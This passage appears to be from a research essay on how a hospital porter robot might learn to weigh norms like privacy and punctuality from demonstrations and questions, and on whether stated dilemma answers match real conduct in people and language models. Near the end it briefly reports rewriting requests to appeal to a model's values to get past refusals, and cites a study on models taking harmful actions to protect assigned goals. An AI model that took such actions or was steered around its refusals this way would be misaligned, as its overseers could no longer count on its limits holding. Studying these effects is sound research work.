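In a study, 15 participants taught a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, while keeping the arm low. Each trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions, and they judged that it did the task better after the training with questions. In a test where the obstacle was closer than it had been during training, the arm trained on demonstrations alone sometimes gave so much weight to avoiding the obstacle that it didn't try to reach the goal. The demonstrations had shown both aims but not how to balance them, just as the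 porter's recordings show both norms but not the ratio between them.

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) applies the same division of labor to norms. Its program learns a separate reward function from each set of demonstrations, then asks questions to find out how to weight these functions. It chooses the questions with a version of volume removal that scores each question by the less informative of its two possible answers.

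In the first experiment, an agent moves around a grid of 36 squares with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. It has 75 steps to help the people and fight the fire. The researchers gave it a reward for fighting the fire, and it learned the norm of helping people from 50 demonstrations by an agent that only helped people. Neither the reward nor the demonstrations show how to balance the two tasks.

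The agent then asked 25 questions, each about which of two attempts was better. A program answered by choosing the attempt that saved more people or, if the numbers were equal, the one that spent more time fighting the fire. The learned weights had to imitate this strict order. The table compares the result with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP), an earlier method that learns a single reward function from comparisons alone.

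| Method | Questions | People saved, out of 6 | Steps spent fighting the fire, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.08 |
| DRLHP | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.32 |

The comparison is a little unfair because DRLHP had no demonstrations and no ready-made reward for fighting the fire. It had to learn from the answers that people and fires mattered at all, while MORAL only had to learn how much they mattered. MORAL is designed this way to avoid wasting questions on what demonstrations already show.

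In a second experiment, the agent delivered packages while it could also help people, clean tiles and avoid breaking vases. With questions chosen by volume removal, its behavior came closer to the desired balance as the number of questions grew. Random questions helped less, and 50 of them led to a worse result than 25. Replacing 10% of the answers with random ones raised the error sharply, but further noise raised it less. Even with 30% random answers, the chosen questions gave slightly better results than random questions with perfect answers.

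The questions could only change how the agent weighted rewards it already had. Both demonstrators, one who helped people and one who cleaned, had avoided the vases, so the agent still learned to break fewer in a test where the answers always favored the attempt that broke more. That is reassuring if the demonstrators are right. But if every porter in a hospital had the same bad habit, a robot that learned from them this way couldn't correct it by asking questions.

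All the answers in these experiments came from programs that applied fixed rules, sometimes with random errors added. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to be so consistent. The results show that a few well-chosen questions can recover a balance if the respondent has one, but they don't show that a porter does.

### Correcting what demonstrations taught badly

Starting from demonstrations can slow learning if the robot draws the wrong conclusion from them. In an earlier example, the robot inferred from the porter's needless mistakes that punctuality weighed almost twice as much as privacy, although the porter had only failed to notice curtains. Suppose this leaves the robot 95% sure that a late medicine is worse than an entry, while the porter believes the opposite but answers wrongly 20% of the time. Three answers in favor of privacy would raise the robot's probability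 that privacy weighs more from 5% to only 77%. If the robot had started at 50%, the same answers would have raised it to 98%.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address this problem. They use the variance test from their earlier work to find out which features the demonstrations taught badly, and a language model to estimate which features don't matter for the task. The robot then edits its posterior before asking anything:

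- For well-taught features, it keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For badly taught features, it discards what it learned and makes the prior flat, so that no weight is more likely than another.
- For irrelevant features, it concentrates the prior near zero.

The robot then chooses questions by information gain as usual. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about the badly taught features, so it asks about them without needing special instruction.

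The researchers tested this in two simulated scenes. In one, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person, and in the other it carries a kitchen utensil past a stove and a person. Each scene had four features that mattered and four irrelevant objects. The robot saw ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four features, then asked questions. To measure what it had learned, the researchers used the true reward to score the movements it rated highest.

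Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited prior beat the unedited one by 13.0% after 5 questions and by 11.3% after 10. The largest gap was 30.8%, after 4 questions. But when the test wrongly flagged a well-taught feature, the robot discarded something it had already learned and had to ask about that feature again.

Merker and her colleagues also had the robot name the badly taught features before asking a question and ask the person to concentrate on them. In a study, 12 people each tried the edited and unedited priors, both with and without these explanations. They answered 10 questions on each of two tasks. The demonstrations had neglected the distance to the laptop in one task and the distance to the person in the other.

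The edited prior and the explanations each improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). Participants also found questions with explanations easier to answer and less tiring. But the conditions were favorable. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the variance test couldn't go wrong. They also told participants what the robot should care about and showed them examples of good behavior, so the study tested how well people could convey assigned priorities rather than their own.

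### When attention to one norm hides the priority

The explanations had a side effect that is important for norm priorities. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the robot's results improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The simulated people considered only the feature the robot had named, so their answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others. As the robot became more certain that the feature mattered, it gave that feature more weight and the others less.

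Some participants noticed a similar problem. One wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves.

A priority is such a balance. Suppose the robot tells the porter that it is unsure about privacy, and asks the porter to focus on privacy when comparing one entry with two late medicines. A porter who does this will ignore the medicines and choose to wait, whatever the ratio. If the robot accounts for this, it learns only that privacy has some weight. If it doesn't, it wrongly concludes that the ratio is at least 2. It could then ask about 20 late medicines, get the same answer, and conclude that the ratio is at least 20.

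The robot should therefore name both norms, for example by saying it is unsure how to weigh privacy against punctuality. The simulations give this some support, since the robot's results didn't decline in the same way when the demonstrations had neglected two features and it named both. Merker and colleagues suggest widening people's attention as the robot becomes more certain about the neglected features, but they haven't tested this.

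The edited prior needs a similar change before the porter's robot can use it. The variance test would probably classify both norms as well taught, so the robot would keep whatever ratio it had inferred from a few needless mistakes. A safer prior would keep what the recordings show about each norm separately, but be flat on the ratio unless the recordings include trade-offs.

### When random questions do as well

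A learner that uses earlier answers to choose its next questions will choose badly if those answers are misleading. Keswani and colleagues simulated three ways this could happen with moral preferences. They compared random questions with two active methods, one based on information gain and one that asks about the cases closest to the boundary between the two answers. For each setting, they simulated 50 people who answered up to 50 questions, and measured how well each method predicted those people's answers to 1,000 new questions.

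| Problem | Active learning still helped | Active learning was no better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| The person's preferences change | Five features, with information gain | Ten features, especially if the change came after 20 or 30 questions |
| The learner uses the wrong kind of model | A few interactions between features that the model leaves out | If-then rules with few features, or many features missing from the model |
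| The person's answers are noisy | Errors in judging each case, with information gain | Weights that vary from one question to the next |

A change in preferences is especially harmful in active learning because the learner stops asking about what it considers settled. Suppose the porter has said that waiting is better than making two entries, even if five medicines would be late, so the robot looks for a ratio between 2.5 and 3. After a bad experience with a late antibiotic, the porter now considers an entry only 1.5 times as bad as a late medicine. The robot keeps asking about ratios above 2.5, the porter keeps answering that going in is better, and the robot settles on 2.5. Random questions would sometimes test a ratio of 2 and reveal the change.

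The damage depended on the number of features and the timing of the change. With five features and a change after 10 questions, information gain overtook random questions again within about 10 more questions, at least when the simulated people had simplified their preferences to the one feature they cared about most. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method did better than random questions at any point up to the fiftieth question, and sometimes they did worse.

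A wrong model makes it hard to tell which questions are informative. In one set of simulations, people followed if-then rules, while the learner assumed fixed weights. With many features, information gain still had a slight advantage after 30 questions, but with few features neither active method beat random questions. A porter might reason that insulin always justifies going in and other medicines never do. No ratio between entries and late medicines describes this porter, so the robot gains little by choosing questions carefully to find one.

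The advantage of information gain over random questions depended on the type of noise. When people had fixed weights but sometimes misjudged a close case, information gain still did better, even with a lot of noise. An example is a porter who always thinks that an entry is 2.5 times as bad as a late medicine but occasionally picks the wrong option. When people's weights varied from one question to the next, the advantage disappeared at almost every noise level. If the porter's ratio is 2 in one answer and 4 in the next, the robot has no fixed ratio to learn.

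These simulations are consistent with the experiments with MORAL. Peschl and his colleagues replaced some answers with random ones, but the simulated person's priorities stayed the same and a weighted sum could represent them closely enough. Active learning works well under those conditions. Whether it suits the porter depends on how stable the porter's priorities are, and studies with real people suggest that moral answers often change.

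Keswani and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as ignoring the first few answers, giving recent ones more weight, or using a model that allows for interactions between features. Most of these require knowing in advance what kind of problem to expect. The porter's robot could also occasionally repeat an old question or ask a random one. It would learn slightly less this way if the porter's priorities were stable, but any instability would be easier to detect.

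### Answers other than one option or the other

So far the porter has had to choose one of two options. Bıyık and colleagues also tried adding an "About Equal" answer for people who can't see much difference, and simulated people then gave fewer wrong answers. A third answer also raises the maximum information a question can provide from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. If the porter says that one entry and two late medicines are about equally bad, the robot learns that the ratio is close to 2, which gives both an upper and a lower bound.

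But a porter may be undecided for two different reasons. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish indifference, when nothing important is at stake, from conflict, when there are strong reasons on both sides. The porter might be indifferent between two equally short corridors but torn between an examination and a dose of insulin.

Flanigan and Si simulated people who felt such conflicts and had to choose anyway. Some always followed one favorite priority, some leaned toward one answer and some chose at random. The learner didn't account for any of these behaviors, and its results became much worse by some measures. When the simulated people could say that they were undecided, the learner needed considerably fewer questions, even if it couldn't tell indifference from conflict. This result assumes that people report indecision honestly.

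Flanigan and Si also prove that a learner can't discover every priority by asking about one case at a time, however well it chooses the questions. Suppose the porter wants interruptions to be spread evenly between two wards. To decide whether to interrupt an examination on the first ward or the second, the porter needs to know which ward had the last interruption. If the question leaves that out, the reasons on each side cancel, and the porter's concern for evenness doesn't affect the answer.

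A small preference for one ward can then decide every answer. In Flanigan and Si's example, a person allocating something valuable cares almost entirely about equality and very slightly about their own family. A learner that treats each case separately infers that only the family matters and gives them everything, which the person would consider close to the worst possible result. Even a learner that knew the person might care about equality couldn't work out from such comparisons how much they care. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities and using these descriptions to interpret their answers. The porter's robot could ask whether it matters who had the last interruption, or show the porter a whole week of deliveries instead of a single delivery.

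## Whether answers to dilemmas match conduct

The porter's answers help the robot only if they reveal the priority it should learn. For that, the porter would have to give the same answer when the robot asks again and act on it at the door. If the porter acts differently, the robot needs a reason to follow the answer rather than the behavior.

### Whether people repeat their answers

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people stick to their decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks. They analyzed only the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 and 52 respectively. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, with the details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognize them.

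For three of the six pairs in the larger study, almost everyone favored the same patient, and participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. Participants disagreed with one another on the other three pairs, and they departed from their own usual answers 12% to 14% of the time. Some people always gave the same answer to these pairs, while others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

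Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. Among the pairs that divided people, answers varied most when the participant's own estimated weights gave the two patients almost equal scores. The Boltzmann formula predicts this, but it is a problem for the robot because active learning selects close calls.

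Repeating a question averages out independent slips, just as observing repeated choices does. With a slip rate of 14%, the majority of three answers is wrong about 5% of the time, and the majority of five about 2%. If a porter's answers split evenly, repetition won't produce a reliable majority, but the split suggests that the two options are about equally bad.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs on average, compared with 89% for the simulated participants, who never changed their minds. Models of two different people agreed on 77.7%, only five percentage points less than models of the same person. The true gap is probably larger, because the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's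 sessions and so contained less noise.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study and analyzed 404 people who completed at least three of its five sessions. These participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time. Models fitted to their answers from different sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Independent slips are as likely after a day as after two weeks, so they wouldn't cause this pattern, and some of the participants' priorities must have drifted. Some people took fewer features into account as the study went on, while others' changes looked random.

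The order of the answers can help the robot distinguish drift from slips. Suppose the porter answers the same question six times, saying "wait" three times and "go in" three times. If the order were random, the chance of getting all of one answer before any of the other would be one in ten. A porter who says "wait" three times and then "go in" three times has therefore probably changed their mind, and the robot should normally follow the later answers. But the answers alone can't rule out that the porter just grew tired of the questions.

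### Whether answers predict behavior

A porter could answer "wait" every time and still walk in. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) compared what people say they would do with what they actually do when they can profit from someone else's pain. They gave 20 people £20 each. In each of 20 rounds, the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to a stranger, and paying the full £1 prevented it. Participants watched the stranger's hand on video and could keep the money they had left, multiplied by up to ten. Another 26 people read a short description and said what they would do.

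People who imagined the choice said they would keep £1.53 on average, while those who faced it kept £12.52. Only 7% of the first group said they would keep any money, but everyone in the second group kept some. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% had predicted that people would keep less when the shocks were real. No shocks were being given at the time, because the video was a recording and the stranger was working with the researchers.

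The two groups differed in other ways too. The people who faced the choice thought they were in a study of economic decisions, while the others imagined a psychology experiment. The written version also asked a single question instead of offering 20 separate payments. FeldmanHall and colleagues acknowledge the first problem but think the difference in results is too large for it to explain.

The researchers then tried more detailed imaginary versions, and people kept more money as the detail increased. In the most detailed one, 15 people met the stranger, felt a sample shock and went through all 20 rounds with imaginary money. They kept about as much as the people who played for real money.

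This experiment set a norm against self-interest rather than against another norm, so it bears most directly on the method that compares norms by how far the porter will walk for each. Suppose the porter claims to be willing to walk 800 meters to avoid an entry and 300 to avoid a late medicine, a ratio of 2.67. The ratio is the same if the porter would really walk only half as far in both cases, but the true ratio is 1.33 if the porter exaggerates by the same factor only about privacy.

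Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, came closer to a norm conflict. They brought 192 students, one at a time, into a room with five mice in one cage and a single mouse in another. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock either way. Of these students, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students only read about the situation, and 66% of them said they would press it.

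All the students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas, most about sacrificing one person to save several. Each extra point of approval for such sacrifices, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14 in the imaginary mouse dilemma. In the real one, it multiplied them by 1.35, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Bostyn and colleagues concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behavior.

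Evans and Brandt (2019), in a commentary on the mouse study, object that the researchers never tested whether 2.14 and 1.35 differ. Evans and Brandt ran that test and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.32), but the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accept that their data can't settle the matter. They still think it more likely that imaginary dilemmas predict imaginary choices better than they predict real ones.

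Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that the students predicted their own behavior rather than saying what would be right. The robot's questions have the same ambiguity, since "What would you do?" and "Which is worse?" can have different answers. Colman and colleagues also doubt that the students believed the shocks would happen. The students said afterward that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shocks would come, but leaving out the most skeptical students didn't change the results.

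Colman and colleagues had found the opposite in a dilemma about meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could save five children from losing a meal by making one other child lose theirs. Among British participants, 91% predicted that they would do this and 80% did. Among Chinese participants, 73% predicted it and 49% did it. Bostyn and Roets reply that the children were far away and would have had no extra meals without the experiment. That may well explain the difference, but if so, the robot can't apply one standard correction to the porter's answers, because the direction of the correction depends on the situation.

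Two newer experiments suggest that answers do partly predict conduct. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, contacted 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier and had them decide which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. The old answers predicted the new decisions, which is impressive after so long, though losing a dollar is a very mild harm.

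Bostyn describes the other experiment in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Hundreds of participants could let two human volunteers receive an electric shock or redirect it to a third. Their answers to imaginary dilemmas two weeks earlier predicted their choices only modestly. When they faced the same choice again after watching the shocks, many reversed their decision, and their first choice did not predict their second.

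The participants' explanations make these reversals look less arbitrary. Some deliberately reversed their earlier choice to spread the pain fairly. A robot that treated the second choice as a mistake would misunderstand them, just as it would misunderstand a porter who wants to spread interruptions evenly between two wards. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) makes a related criticism of the mouse study. A student who doesn't press the button may have a principle against causing harm, but may also have chosen at random or made a mistake.

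### The same gap in language models

Researchers can compare a language model's answers with its behavior much more easily. Liu, Ghate and colleagues built ConflictScope for this purpose in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2026). A user supplies a list of values, and for each pair ConflictScope generates situations in which a chatbot has to favor one value over the other. It then filters out unrealistic situations and those without a genuine conflict.

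In one example, a 74-year-old woman has terminal cancer but believes medication will help. Her daughter asks a chatbot whether to tell her. Honesty favors advising the daughter to explain the diagnosis, while harmlessness favors focusing on the mother's comfort and avoiding the subject.

Liu and colleagues test each model in two ways. In the first, the model picks one of the two actions from a list. In the second, another language model plays the user, and the model under test replies freely. ConflictScope identifies which value each response favors and combines the results into a ranking.

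The models ranked values differently when they replied freely, giving less priority to protective values such as harmlessness and more to personal values such as the user's autonomy. This may be because the list shows the model both actions, while a user's message mostly draws attention to what the user wants. Similarly, the porter might think carefully about privacy when the robot asks about it, but mainly about the medicine when carrying it.

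Liu and colleagues also put a detailed ranking of values in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. This improved the match between the models' behavior and the intended ranking by 14%. Stating a priority therefore helps, but a developer can't assume a model will follow it.

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares ten models' answers to a questionnaire about values with their choices in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models generally gave less priority to abstract values about society, and more to values about individuals and relationships, than they had in the questionnaire. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews such studies and concludes that models have structured priorities, but that these depend on how researchers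 elicit them.

Tim ranked models' values from their replies to single requests, then tested whether the rankings predicted behavior in longer conversations. An automated auditor talked to four models about 20 pairs of values and scored how strongly each model expressed each value. The value that ranked higher usually scored higher too. But this was an easy test, because Tim had picked pairs for which the rankings predicted strong preferences.

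The predictions were weaker for GPT-4.1-mini, whose values had more similar scores. For example, its ranking implies that "dramatic craft" should prevail over "narrative restraint" 85% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% of the time for Grok-4's.

The rankings didn't predict refusals well. Tim took requests that models sometimes refuse and rewrote them to appeal to values the model ranked highly. This generally didn't make the models more willing to help. Tim suggests that training has given them something like hard rules that override other values. If so, a ranking based on ordinary requests won't show where such a rule overrides the other values, just as the porter's choices in small conflicts don't show whether privacy always comes first.

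### Whether there is one ordering to find

Answers and behavior might also differ because neither follows a single ordering. In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) represent a language model's priorities as a graph. Each instruction or value is a point, and an arrow from A to B means the model puts A before B in a given context. The context includes the user, the earlier conversation, the time and outside information. For example, the model may put creativity before factual accuracy for a novelist and reverse that order for a researcher.

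The arrows can also form a cycle, in which A comes before B, B before C, and C before A. Tang and colleagues conclude that a single, stable set of priorities is very hard to achieve. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often arrows reverse or form cycles. They also deliberately leave open how to measure which value a model puts first.

Fixed weights can produce both effects, so neither proves that the porter lacks a consistent priority. Suppose an entry has weight 3, a late medicine weight 1 and a breach of a hygiene norm weight 4. The porter then makes these choices:

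- The porter accepts one late medicine to avoid one entry, so privacy comes before punctuality.
- The porter breaches hygiene once to keep five medicines on time, so punctuality comes before hygiene.
- The porter accepts one entry to avoid one hygiene breach, so hygiene comes before privacy.

These arrows form a cycle, although the same three weights explain every choice. The cycle arises because the number of late medicines changes between choices. The robot should therefore look for an ordering of outcomes, such as one entry against five late medicines, rather than an ordering of norms. Only a cycle among the same outcomes in the same circumstances would rule out fixed weights.

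Some reversals do need a richer model, such as one that weights insulin and vitamin tablets separately or records who had the last interruption. A single rule can still cover all these cases, but each new detail requires more questions.

Tang and colleagues add that some conflicts have no answer that everyone would accept. They suggest that a model could decline to answer, explain several views or let the user set the priorities. Declining or explaining would be little help to a robot at the door, because the medicine will be late if it does nothing. The hospital could set the priority, but that wouldn't reveal the porter's.

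### Getting answers that are closer to behavior

The robot can make its questions more realistic. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* found that people took dilemmas based on historical events more seriously than trolley problems and spent more time on them. That doesn't prove that their answers predicted their conduct better, but FeldmanHall and colleagues' most detailed version suggests that realism can improve prediction too.

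The dilemma also needs the right details. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, studied how moral judgments depend on the decision-maker's role. When they moved the dilemma to a more familiar setting, the effect of role reversed. The robot should therefore ask about the porter's own ward and job, preferably while it is in the corridor with the medicines.

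The robot can also ask people for their reasons, which Keswani and colleagues mention as an alternative to relying on choices alone. In the experiment with human volunteers, participants who made two opposite choices because they wanted to share the pain fairly could explain this in one sentence, though it was not apparent from the choices themselves. The robot can test a stated reason by changing the detail that supposedly matters and seeing whether the answer changes.

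Finally, the robot can combine answers with observed choices. Transport economists do this with surveys and records of real trips. They assume that the same weights lie behind both, but that people may choose more or less reliably in a survey and may lean toward certain answers. For the porter, the model could be

log-odds of going in on the ward = β₁ × (q × late medicines avoided − p × entries)

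log-odds of going in when answering = β₂ × (q × late medicines avoided − p × entries) + c.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of going in divided by the probability of waiting. The weights p and q are the same in both equations, while β₁ and β₂ allow reliability to differ between them. The constant c is a bias that doesn't depend on the stakes, such as a tendency to say "wait" because it sounds more respectful.

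Suppose the porter, when asked, is torn between one entry and four late medicines, and also between two entries and seven late medicines. The second entry adds three late medicines, so the ratio is 3, not the 4 that the first answer alone would suggest. The extra medicine reflects the lean toward waiting. If the porter doesn't lean this way on the ward, they should be torn there between one entry and three late medicines, which the robot can check against its recordings.

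The method can't correct every exaggeration. If the porter doubles the importance of privacy whenever the robot asks about it, the answers will fit a ratio twice as high as the true one, and the error won't show up in c. Economists can test whether the same weights fit both kinds of data because they have records of many real trips. A robot that sees about two conflicts a month would have to wait a long time for a meaningful test.

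### Which should count when they differ

The main argument for trusting considered answers is that people do much that nobody would want a robot to copy. The porter gets tired, misreads curtains and wants to get to lunch. The people who kept £12.52 while a stranger apparently suffered showed what they would do for money, but few of them would probably recommend it as a rule for machines. A robot can follow the priority the porter believes in without the temptations that make this hard for the porter.

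The definition of a norm also supports this view, because a norm depends partly on what people demand of each other, and they express those demands largely in words. If every porter says that interrupting an examination is worse than delivering one medicine late, and complains when a colleague interrupts one, that is good evidence of the priority even if they all sometimes interrupt examinations themselves.

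However, an answer has no consequences for the porter. People may say what makes them look good, and they can be badly wrong about what a real situation will be like. A real choice also reflects details that a question leaves out. The porter may notice that a patient is in pain, or that the doctor is only chatting, without thinking to mention it. In the mouse experiment, more people protected the larger group when the choice was real than said they would, so it isn't clear that the answers were morally better than the behavior.

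Whether the answer or the behavior should count depends on why they differ. The robot could show the porter a recording of the porter entering, alongside the answer "wait", and ask what happened. If the porter was hurrying to lunch or hadn't noticed the examination, the answer should count. If the medicine was insulin and the question had described a routine tablet, the behavior should count for insulin, and the robot should ask a better question. If the porter still can't choose between the two after thinking about it, the hospital will have to decide.
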